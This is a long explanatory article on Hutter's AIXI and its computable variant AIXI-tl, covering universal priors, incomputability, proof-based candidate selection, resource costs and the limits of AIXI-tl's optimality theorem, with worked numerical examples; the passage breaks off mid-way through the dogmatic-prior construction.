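# AIXI-tl and the use of unlimited-computation models in AI alignment

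## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to learn about an unknown world and plan its actions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the late 1990s by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how to act well over many steps in a world whose probabilities are already known. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which dates from the 1960s, describes how to predict a stream of data without knowing what process produces it. Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on the data it predicts, whereas AIXI's actions change what it later observes. The name joins "AI" to ξ, the Greek letter xi, which Hutter uses for his version of Solomonoff's probabilities.

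Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs infinite computation. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, Legg wrote that the theory had mainly been used to study superintelligent machines mathematically. It still has that use. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Hutter and Legg treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, also reason about AIXI. Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXI-tl, by limiting the length and running time of the programs involved.

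### Agent and environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The environment can be anything that receives actions and returns percepts, such as a game, a factory or a human teacher. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward can be given for almost anything.

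*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins each cycle and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and switch.

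A policy, such as "always guess 1", is a rule that picks the next action from the history of actions and percepts so far. Its value is the total future reward expected from following it, given that history. The planning horizon is how far ahead rewards are counted, and changing it can reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly settles on a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. The quick agent is ahead after 100 cycles, by about 90 to 36, but behind after 1,000, by about 900 to 936. Hutter also points out that a chess player with a horizon of one move would play very badly, even if the reward tracked the number of pieces on the board. He regards the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI.

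AIXI is meant for an agent that does not know its environment's probabilities. If the agent knew them, it could calculate the best policy, given enough time.

### Programs as hypotheses

Such an agent needs a list of the environments it might face and a starting probability for each. Hutter's list contains every environment a program could simulate. The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other by running a program written on its tape as a string of bits. In AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts as output. Hutter assumes only that the true environment follows computable probabilities, meaning that some program can calculate them. The environment can still be random, since a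 program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict the result.

Many hypotheses fit any given history. The rule 2k fits the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and gives 10 as the next number, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor. Program length makes simplicity measurable. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, but a long random string generally has no program much shorter than itself. The length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, K.

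Solomonoff used program length to give every string of data a starting probability, the universal prior. Imagine filling the input tape of a universal Turing machine U by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here p ranges over the programs whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, which depends somewhat on the choice of universal machine. Coin tosses produce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Some programs stop producing output partway, so the probabilities can add up to less than one. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure.

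To predict the next symbol, one discards every program that contradicts the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. This is Solomonoff induction, and its guarantee is remarkably strong. Let μ be the true distribution behind a sequence of 0s and 1s. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

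The left side is the expected squared gap between the predicted and the true probability, summed over infinitely many predictions. If the shortest description of the source takes 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the gap must approach zero.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter obtained AIXI by putting a version of this prior, extended to take actions as input, where decision theory calls for known probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the whole agent on one line. In cycle k, with its horizon at cycle m, AIXI takes the action

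$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and each q is a hypothesis.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right. The last sum includes every program q that, when U runs it on the actions a₁ to a_m, outputs exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to o_m r_m. The percepts before cycle k have already occurred, so the sum permanently excludes any program that gets one of them wrong. AIXI does all its learning this way, with no training phase and no separate rule for revising beliefs. Each remaining program contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), and the total is the weight of one possible future under one series of actions.

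The square bracket contains the reward that this future would bring. To its left, sums and maxima alternate, one pair for each cycle, and the calculation runs backwards from the horizon. In the final cycle, the sum averages over the possible percepts, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. That average goes into the average for the cycle before, and so on back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action instead of its value. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can branch. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, ten cycles give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, branches. A true average would be divided by the total weight of the surviving programs, but Hutter omits this division because it scales every action's value equally.

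Suppose that just two hypotheses fit the history, a 3-bit program and a 5-bit program. (Real ones would be far longer, and infinitely many would fit.) Their weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125, and dividing each by the total of 0.15625 gives 0.8 and 0.2. Action A pays 0.5 under both hypotheses. Action B pays 0.4 under the 3-bit hypothesis and 1 under the 5-bit one. If only the next reward counts, the values are:

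- A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50
- B: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52

AIXI chooses B, although A yields more reward under the hypothesis that is four times as probable. It does not pick one hypothesis and act as if it were true.

A small change to the numbers shows how the horizon affects AIXI's choice. If B's reward is only 0.35 under the 3-bit hypothesis, its expected reward over one cycle falls to 0.48, which is less than A's 0.5. With two cycles left, however, trying B first is useful because its reward reveals which hypothesis is right. An agent that receives 0.35 can switch to A, for a total of 0.85, and one that receives 1 can repeat B, for a total of 2. The expected total is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.08. Starting with A reveals nothing and gives an expected total of 1.00 at best, so AIXI tries B first. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI explores in this way without a special bonus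 for novelty, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### Why no computer can run it

The branching search is enormous but finite. The sum over hypotheses makes AIXI incomputable, meaning that no program can implement it, however much time and memory the program has.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the decider cannot exist.

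AIXI's sum has the same problem. To evaluate it, one must know which programs reproduce the history. A 40-bit program that has run for a billion steps without printing the next percept may print it on the following step or never, and no general method can determine which. One cannot ignore the program either, because short programs carry the most weight. One can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight once it has reproduced the history. The running total then rises towards the true sum, but one can never tell how much is still missing.

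A quantity is limit computable if some procedure gives preliminary answers that converge on the right one. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable when suitably normalised, but Jan Leike showed in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that AIXI by default is not. Anything beyond limit computable requires a halting oracle, an imagined device that determines in one step whether a given program halts. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best is limit computable, because it doesn't have to distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference.

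### The Cartesian boundary

AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as consisting of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape. The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that the agent and environment are separate in this way and affect each other only through actions and percepts. The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances.

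Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this arrangement with a man, Alexei, playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nothing in the environment can therefore overwrite the agent's policy. A program on a physical computer lacks this protection, and much of the criticism of AIXI starts from that difference.

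### What AIXI maximises

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence itself. Informally, they take it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, V is the value of the policy in environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations would score higher. The measure is incomputable because K is. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness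 (2011) acknowledge that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

AIXI has the highest average score of any agent under the prior, but no agent can do best in every environment. Hutter proves this with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and action 1 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will earn 0 forever in one of them, whichever action it takes first. Hutter also shows that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but this is a modest claim, which he calls a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Solomonoff's guarantee does not ensure that AIXI chooses well either. AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but choosing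 well also requires accurate predictions for the actions it does not take.

AIXI's top score on Legg and Hutter's measure is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's own equations. Anyone who accepts the weights 2^(−K) gets AIXI as the ideal agent almost automatically, so critics should focus on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the more practical objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

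Legg and Hutter accept that, under their weighting, the more intelligent choice can lead to a worse outcome. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each time the player says yes, he wins the note. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player has noticed the pattern and says yes. The questioner then shoots him, as planned from the start. A player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived, but Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible player's choice more intelligent.

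## How does AIXI-tl work?

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) introduced AIXI-tl as a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. The t and l stand for limits on running time and program length. AIXI-tl searches through other programs that could serve as the agent, instead of trying to evaluate the AIXI equation. In each cycle, it takes the action that one of these programs proposes.

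The design assumes that a powerful enough general-purpose computer can behave intelligently, which Hutter regards as the basis of AI research. If so, some program makes it behave intelligently. Suppose that this program is l bits long and needs at most t steps of computation per cycle. Nobody knows which program it is, but an agent could run all of the roughly 2^l programs of that length or shorter and copy the best. Ideally, the agent would match every t-step program while using only t steps per cycle. Hutter warns that such an agent may not exist, and settles for one that takes about 2^l times as long.

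Each candidate program in this search takes the history and returns an action, so it represents the agent, whereas the hypotheses in the AIXI equation represent the environment.

### Why a candidate's word is not enough

In his lecture slides, Hutter compares the plan to the idea that enough monkeys at typewriters will eventually produce Shakespeare, or an AI program. The hard part is finding the right page. If a person picks it out, the intelligence comes from the person, so AIXI-tl needs a mechanical rule for picking the best candidate program.

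The natural measure is a candidate's value under the universal prior. Let h be the history so far, and let R(p, q, h) be the total reward from now until the horizon if candidate p chooses the actions and hypothesis q supplies the percepts. The value of p is then

$$V_\xi^p(h) = \sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(p,q,h)$$

AIXI compares plans by the same undivided sum, so the value of a single candidate is incomputable too.

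Hutter's solution is to have each candidate output a rating of itself. In each cycle, a candidate program p outputs an action and a number w, its claimed value. Running all the candidates and copying the one with the highest w would fail without a further safeguard, because one very short program outputs action 0 and a w of one trillion in every cycle, regardless of the history, and AIXI-tl would copy it almost every time.

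Waiting until such programs earn less reward than they claimed would not work well either. Each claim is about the average reward over many possible futures, so one poor result does not refute it. In Hutter's pair of environments where the first action fixes all later rewards, the poor result would also come too late to change them.

He therefore admits only programs that never overrate themselves. A candidate program p is a valid approximation, written VA(p), if its claim never exceeds its value:

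$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\iff \text{for every history } h:\quad w_p(h)\,\le\, V_\xi^p(h)$$

The condition covers every history that could occur in any cycle, including those the agent will never see. It sets no minimum for the claim. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so a program that always claims 0 is a valid approximation, but a useless one.

Running a program cannot establish this condition, because there are infinitely many histories to try and no way to calculate the value for comparison. AIXI-tl therefore requires a mathematical proof, based on the program's code, that the condition holds.

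The true value is incomputable, but the proof only has to show that it is at least as high as the claim, and a partial sum is enough for that. For example, a candidate for the coin game might always guess 1. In each cycle, it runs a few hypotheses on the history for a limited number of steps. When a hypothesis reproduces the history, the candidate keeps running it to see how much reward guessing 1 would earn up to the horizon. It then multiplies each reward by the hypothesis's weight and outputs the sum as its claim. Since no reward is negative, the hypotheses it missed could only have added to the total, so a proof can show from the code alone that the claim is never too high.

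This argument works only if the value is a sum that hasn't been divided by the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. If the value were a true average, a candidate would have to know that total, which no program can calculate. Each newly found hypothesis could also lower the average, so a partial result could overstate it.

With more time, a program of this kind can test more hypotheses and compare more plans. Hutter describes a sequence of provably valid programs whose estimates of their own value rise towards the value of the best possible policy, which AIXI follows. He expects AIXI-tl to behave more and more like AIXI "in some sense" as its limits increase.

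### The algorithm

AIXI-tl has a third limit, l_P, which is the maximum length of a proof in bits. Before its first action, it prepares a list of candidate programs:

1. It writes out every string of l_P bits and checks whether the string encodes a proof that some program is a valid approximation. Whenever it finds such a proof, it keeps the program.
2. It discards every program longer than l bits.
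3. It attaches a timer to each remaining program. If a program has not produced an action and a claim after t steps in any cycle, AIXI-tl stops it and fills in an arbitrary action and a claim of 0.

It then repeats the following steps in every cycle:

4. It runs every program on the list, giving each one the history so far.
5. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
6. It receives the next percept and adds it to the history.

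The first step is purely mechanical. A formal proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it line by line. AIXI-tl finds its proofs by trying every possible string, almost all of which are gibberish.

AIXI-tl searches for proofs because no program can determine, for every candidate, whether it is a valid approximation. A candidate might run an unrelated computation in the background and output an estimate of 0 until that computation halts and a trillion afterward. A program that correctly classified every such candidate would solve Turing's halting problem. A proof search avoids this by rejecting any candidate it cannot prove valid, even if it is valid.

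AIXI-tl runs the search only once. An approximation must hold for every history to be valid, so later observations cannot add programs to the list or remove them. The timer doesn't affect validity either, because a claim of 0 cannot be an overestimate when rewards are never negative.

In the fourth step, the programs receive the actions that AIXI-tl took, though most of them will have proposed something else. Hutter keeps the programs whose proposals weren't chosen, since any of them may have the best proposal in a later cycle. The programs also keep their working memory between cycles, so they don't have to process the whole history again. Hutter considers this memory essential for a fair comparison, because probably no useful AI system starts from scratch before every action.

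A program's claim refers to the reward it would collect if it chose every action from now until the horizon. But in AIXI-tl, a different program can win the next vote and choose the next action.

Hutter sees some resemblance between AIXI-tl and human thinking. A person considers several possible reactions, estimates the consequences of each as well as time allows, and picks the one that looks best. AIXI-tl does this far less efficiently, because it requires a rigorous proof for every estimate and finds the proofs by blind search.

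### A vote among three candidates

The one-cycle example used earlier for AIXI also works here. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 under both the 3-bit hypothesis (weight 0.125) and the 5-bit hypothesis (weight 0.03125). Action B gives 0.4 under the 3-bit hypothesis and 1 under the 5-bit one. Suppose there is also an action C, which gives no reward under either.

Three short programs compete. The A-program always proposes A, and the B-program always proposes B. Each calculates its claim by running as many hypotheses as it has time for and adding up the weighted rewards. The C-program always proposes C and always claims 10.

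If t allows enough time for the 3-bit hypothesis only, the A-program claims 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625 and the B-program claims 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. If t allows enough time for both hypotheses, the claims increase to the true values:

| Program | True value | Claim with time for one hypothesis | Claim with time for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-program | 0.0781 | 0.0625 | 0.0781 |
| B-program | 0.0813 | 0.0500 | 0.0813 |
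| C-program | 0 | 10 (not admitted) | 10 (not admitted) |

The first step of the algorithm excludes the C-program from the vote. Its claim is false, so a sound system of logic cannot prove that the program is a valid approximation.

With the shorter time limit, AIXI-tl follows the A-program. AIXI would have chosen B, which has the higher value, but the B-program could not justify a high enough claim in time. With the longer limit, the B-program can justify a higher claim, so AIXI-tl follows it and chooses B, as AIXI would, even though neither program has changed its proposal.

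### The theorem and the three costs

Hutter compares programs by their claims. He calls one program "effectively more or equally intelligent" than another if its claim is at least as high for every history. His theorem concerns any candidate program p that meets three conditions: it is at most l bits long, it takes at most t steps per cycle, and some proof of at most l_P bits shows that it is a valid approximation. AIXI-tl is then effectively more or equally intelligent than p:

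$$w_{\text{AIXI-}tl}(h)\;\ge\; w_p(h)\quad\text{for every history } h$$

The proof is short. Since p meets all three conditions, it is on AIXI-tl's list and the timer never interrupts it. AIXI-tl adopts the highest claim on the list, which cannot be lower than p's claim. Nobody has to know what p is, or even that it exists, to build AIXI-tl. The theorem's guarantee is limited, however, because it compares programs by their claims, and a program that acts well may be unable to prove that it does.

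Hutter gives three resource requirements for the agent. The notation O(·) means that the requirement is at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets.

- Program length: O(log(l · t · l_P))
- Set-up time: O(l_P² · 2^(l_P))
- Time per cycle: O(t · 2^l)

The program is short because it contains none of the candidates. Its code consists of a proof checker, a simulator for running other programs, and the three limits. Writing a number n takes about log₂ n bits, so raising t from a million to a trillion adds about 20 bits to AIXI-tl.

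The time per cycle is the number of candidate programs multiplied by the time allowed to each. With l = 20 there are about a million programs, and if each may take a million steps, a cycle takes about 10¹² steps. Each extra bit of program length doubles the time. The table ignores the constant factor and assumes a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| l in bits | Candidate programs | Steps per cycle, if t = 1,000,000 | Time per cycle |
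|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 40 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | 35 years |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹²⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁰⁹ years |

More hardware makes little difference. The candidates can run in parallel, but a million computers would only allow programs 20 bits longer.

A 400-bit program is still tiny, taking up only 50 bytes, the same as 50 characters of plain text. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, Seth Lloyd (2002) calculated how many elementary operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the big bang. Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a physical system can perform per second, in proportion to its energy. Lloyd combined this limit with estimates of the universe's density and age to get about 10¹²⁰ operations, or about 10¹²³ with some constant factors that he had rounded away.

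The number of 400-bit candidates is therefore roughly equal to Lloyd's main estimate. A computer made of the whole observable universe, running since the big bang, could have run each candidate for about one step. If each needs a million steps, a single cycle of AIXI-tl takes about 2,600 times as many steps as even the higher estimate allows. Omohundro (2014) makes the same point in *The Whole Universe Can’t Search 500 Bits*, using a later figure from Lloyd of 10¹²² operations, or roughly 2⁴⁰⁶.

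Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers in the world had performed 10³¹ operations in the two years before his estimate. One cycle of AIXI-tl with candidate programs only 100 bits long would take more than 100,000 times as many.

The set-up usually takes much longer than a cycle. A proof about a program has to include the program, so it must be at least as long, and Hutter expects it to be far longer. Even if 200 bits, or 25 characters, were enough for every proof, which is very optimistic, the search would take about 200² × 2²⁰⁰, or 6 × 10⁶⁴, steps, so the 20-bit agent that needs only 17 minutes per cycle would in practice never reach its first cycle.

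Hutter uses encryption to illustrate how much computation the set-up phase would need. RSA protects messages with a large public number, and anyone who knows the two prime factors of that number can read them. AIXI could read them because a short program can find the factors, and AIXI puts no limit on how long a program runs. AIXI-tl could in theory find the factors once during set-up and decrypt messages easily afterwards, but no practical amount of set-up time would be enough.

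He concludes that a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy environments. Cleverer ways of finding programs and proofs might reduce the computation needed, but he thinks it will almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor of 2^l without making the agent less general.

### Limits on candidates, not on hypotheses

Hutter's algorithm applies the length limit l and the time limit t to the candidate programs. The value that a candidate must not overstate is still a sum over every hypothesis that fits the history, however long or slow. Some descriptions of AIXI-tl mistakenly apply the limits to the hypotheses instead, though this would be a reasonable way to make AIXI computable. The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in an article on AIXI for the website Arbital, describes AIXI-tl as an agent that considers only hypotheses shorter than l that run within time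 t. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, also describes it as limiting the length and running time of the environment's program.

A candidate program can be much shorter than the hypotheses under which it does well. For example, "always guess 1" is a tiny program, but it earns good rewards under a long hypothesis that simulates how each coin spins and bounces. That reward counts toward the program's value, even if the hypothesis is thousands of bits longer than l.

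Slow hypotheses also count toward a candidate's value. Hutter gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program can calculate slowly and a longer one much faster. Suppose an environment rewards the agent for predicting these digits, and the simplest hypothesis uses the slow program. A candidate can use the fast program instead. If a proof shows that the two always give the same digits, the candidate can claim the reward expected under the slow hypothesis without running it. Hutter considers this an important advantage of proofs, because short, slow hypotheses contribute most of a candidate's value. In the three-way vote above, the B-program could have won even with the shorter time limit if it had contained a provably correct shortcut for the 5-bit hypothesis.

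An agent that limits its hypotheses does appear in Hutter's chapter, as a separate design that he presents just before AIXI-tl. He calls it AIξ^tl, and the similar name may have caused some of the confusion. A more descriptive name is the truncated-hypothesis agent. It replaces the universal prior with

$$\xi^{tl}(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions}) = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\ t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions})$$

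Here each ρ is a program that calculates the probability of a series of percepts, given a series of actions. The rest of the AIXI equation stays the same, including the search through every branch up to the horizon.

This agent gives no weight to a hypothesis that exceeds either limit. Hutter thinks this is acceptable for many problems, such as classifying examples that come from a simple source or finding the minimum of a function that is quick to calculate. The agent is less suitable when the environment contains a sophisticated opponent or depends on something very hard to simulate, such as the chemistry of biological molecules.

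The truncated-hypothesis agent has one clear advantage, which is that it needs no proofs. It has a finite number of hypotheses with a time limit on each, so it can calculate the value of every action for itself and does not depend on other programs' claims. But it has to pay for the branching search. With |A| possible actions, |E| possible percepts and h cycles left before the horizon, one decision takes

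$$O\big(|A|^h\,|E|^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t\big)$$

steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000,000, the ten-cycle search described earlier, with its million or so branches, raises the cost of a decision from 10¹² steps to 10¹⁸. AIXI-tl has no such factor because it leaves the planning to its candidates, which may plan in any way that fits within t steps.

Hutter moved on from this design mainly because the agent only outperforms weak competitors, rather than because of the computation it requires. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter account of the theory, he makes this objection and also calls the resulting approximation crude. The agent's optimality result compares it with agents that have a t-step model of the environment and search every branch by brute force. In chess, this means that it can beat any program that examines all continuations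 within the time limit. Such a program plays very badly because the number of continuations grows too quickly for it to look far ahead. Good chess programs take shortcuts, and AIXI-tl's candidates are free to do the same.

Hutter compares the two designs to voting systems. The truncated-hypothesis agent takes a weighted majority vote, in which every hypothesis influences the decision in proportion to its weight. AIXI-tl takes a "best vote", in which a single candidate decides.

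The difference also affects Katayama's argument that his own agent, Unlimited Computable AI, is more powerful than AIXI-tl. His agent considers hypotheses of every length, but it writes them in a programming language in which every program finishes. This avoids the halting problem, so the agent can calculate the value of each action to any precision. It could still run forever when comparing two exactly equal values, since it would have to check infinitely many digits. Katayama prevents this by adding random digits to the end of each hypothesis's starting probability, which makes the decision computable with probability 1.

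Katayama calls the agent more powerful because its language can express every program with a fixed time limit, and because it sets no limit on program length. This is correct when the comparison is with the truncated-hypothesis agent. But AIXI-tl already evaluates its candidates against hypotheses of every length, including programs that Katayama's language excludes because they might never finish.

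## What does AIXI-tl's optimality proof guarantee?

Hutter describes AIXI-tl as "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The theorem compares only the reward estimates of programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. It doesn't guarantee that AIXI-tl will earn more reward than the other agents.

### Ranking by value and ranking by claim

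Hutter's basic ranking of agents uses value. A policy p is at least as intelligent as p′ if its value under the universal prior is at least as high after every history:

$$p \succeq p' \iff V_\xi^{p}(h) \ge V_\xi^{p'}(h)\quad\text{for every history } h$$

AIXI comes first by construction when agents are ranked by value. No program can compute that value, so Hutter's theorem uses the effective intelligence order, which instead ranks programs by the estimate each one outputs of its own value.

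Taken alone, this order favors programs that overstate their value. The earlier C-program, which always claims 10 and earns nothing, ranks above the two programs that don't overstate theirs. The order is useful only among valid approximations, and even there a higher claim doesn't imply a higher value. For example, a program that claims 0.5 and has a value of 0.5 outranks one that claims 0.2 and has a value of 0.8.

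### A skilled program that loses the vote

Suppose that program S behaves like a skilled human and fits within both limits. It would achieve a value of 0.9 out of a possible 1, and it estimates its value at 0.9. The estimate comes from something like experience and intuition, and no proof of l_P bits or fewer shows that S never overestimates its value. AIXI-tl therefore discards S during set-up. Program R follows a crude rule and estimates its value at 0.5, but it has a proof of validity. If no other remaining program gives a higher estimate, AIXI-tl follows R. The optimality theorem still holds because it covers only programs with a short enough proof of validity, which S lacks.

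A programmer could get S onto the list by making it claim 0 in every cycle. That would make the required proof easy, and S would still earn 0.9 if it were in control. The theorem would then apply to S. AIXI-tl would still follow R, but it would count as effectively more intelligent than S because R claims 0.5 and S claims 0.

To win, S would have to justify a claim above 0.5 within the time limit. One way is to simulate its own future choices under many hypotheses, but each simulated choice takes about as long as a real one. If S needs a tenth of its time to choose an action, it can simulate at most nine further choices per cycle.

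Hutter acknowledges this limit. He doubts that any sophisticated program finds good actions without some process of justifying them, but he accepts that the program may not be able to turn that justification into a value estimate in reasonable time. For example, a chess player may have an excellent reason for a move but be unable to convert it into a value summed over every computable environment.

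Hutter also lists the problem that some valid programs have only very long proofs of validity, and others have none in the chosen system of logic. A program can avoid this by checking its claim in every cycle and claiming 0 whenever the check fails. This makes its validity easy to prove from its code, but the checking uses up the time it needs to make a high claim.

### Changing programs halfway through a plan

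AIXI-tl's expected reward can also be lower than the winning program's estimate, even though no program on its list overestimates its own expected reward. The estimate assumes that the winning program will keep choosing the actions, but another program may be selected at the next step.

Suppose that program P wins the first vote with a valid claim of 0.5, based on a plan that yields reward later. In the next cycle, P runs short of time and claims only 0.1, although its plan is still worth 0.5. Another program then wins with a valid claim of 0.2, abandons P's plan and earns 0.2. Neither program claimed more than its plan was worth, but AIXI-tl earned less than half of the 0.5 it claimed at the start.

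Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually very difficult. Replacing a player between games is much easier. He therefore expects little trouble in environments that consist of loosely connected episodes, but he has no general solution.

### Opponents outside the limits

The theorem doesn't cover programs that need more than t steps per cycle, and some of them can far outperform AIXI-tl. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) sets out the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and choosing, at each step, a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

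The same trick works against AIXI-tl. An environment can run a copy of AIXI-tl and reward the agent only for pressing whichever of two buttons the copy does not press. AIXI-tl earns nothing in this environment, however long it runs. A program that also ran a copy and did the opposite would collect every reward. It would need more time than AIXI-tl takes, and therefore far more than t steps, so its success is consistent with the theorem.

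### Does AIXI-tl converge to AIXI?

Hutter expects AIXI-tl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's as all three limits grow, but he does not prove it.

For any single history, the argument starts from Hutter's sequence of provably valid programs with ever better claims. Once the limits are large enough, the list contains a program whose claim is within a small margin ε of the best achievable value. AIXI-tl follows the program with the highest claim, and that program's value cannot be lower than its claim, so the chosen action begins a plan worth within ε of the best. If one action is strictly better than the others, AIXI-tl will choose it once ε is smaller than the difference in value between it and the next best action.

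This is weaker than convergence over a whole run, because how large the limits must be depends on the history. Limits that are sufficient in cycle 10 may be too small in cycle 1,000. Hutter considers this harmless because a different program can win in each cycle, but all the programs come from one list that AIXI-tl fixes before it starts. No general method can calculate how large the limits must be, since such a method would make the incomputable value computable.

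*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves a result for a different agent from AIXI-tl, the limit-computable one that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. If the margin shrinks over time, the difference between this agent's value and the optimal value approaches zero.

### How a prior can enforce any policy

Even if AIXI-tl fully converged to AIXI, that would not establish how good AIXI is. AIXI is optimal relative to the universal prior, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any string by at most a constant, and so changes the bound on the total error of Solomonoff induction by at most a constant too.

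Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π for as long as π promises more than a tiny reward. The policy can be as pointless as doing nothing. They scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1, and proceed as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted combination of all computable environments.
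2. Define an environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ while the agent follows π. After the agent's first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They call this outcome "hell".
3. Choose a small number ε and combine the two, giving most of the weight to ν:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture ξ′ is still universal because it includes ξ, which gives every computable environment some weight. The weights add up to less than one, which is allowed for a semimeasure. Some universal machine therefore has ξ′ as its prior.

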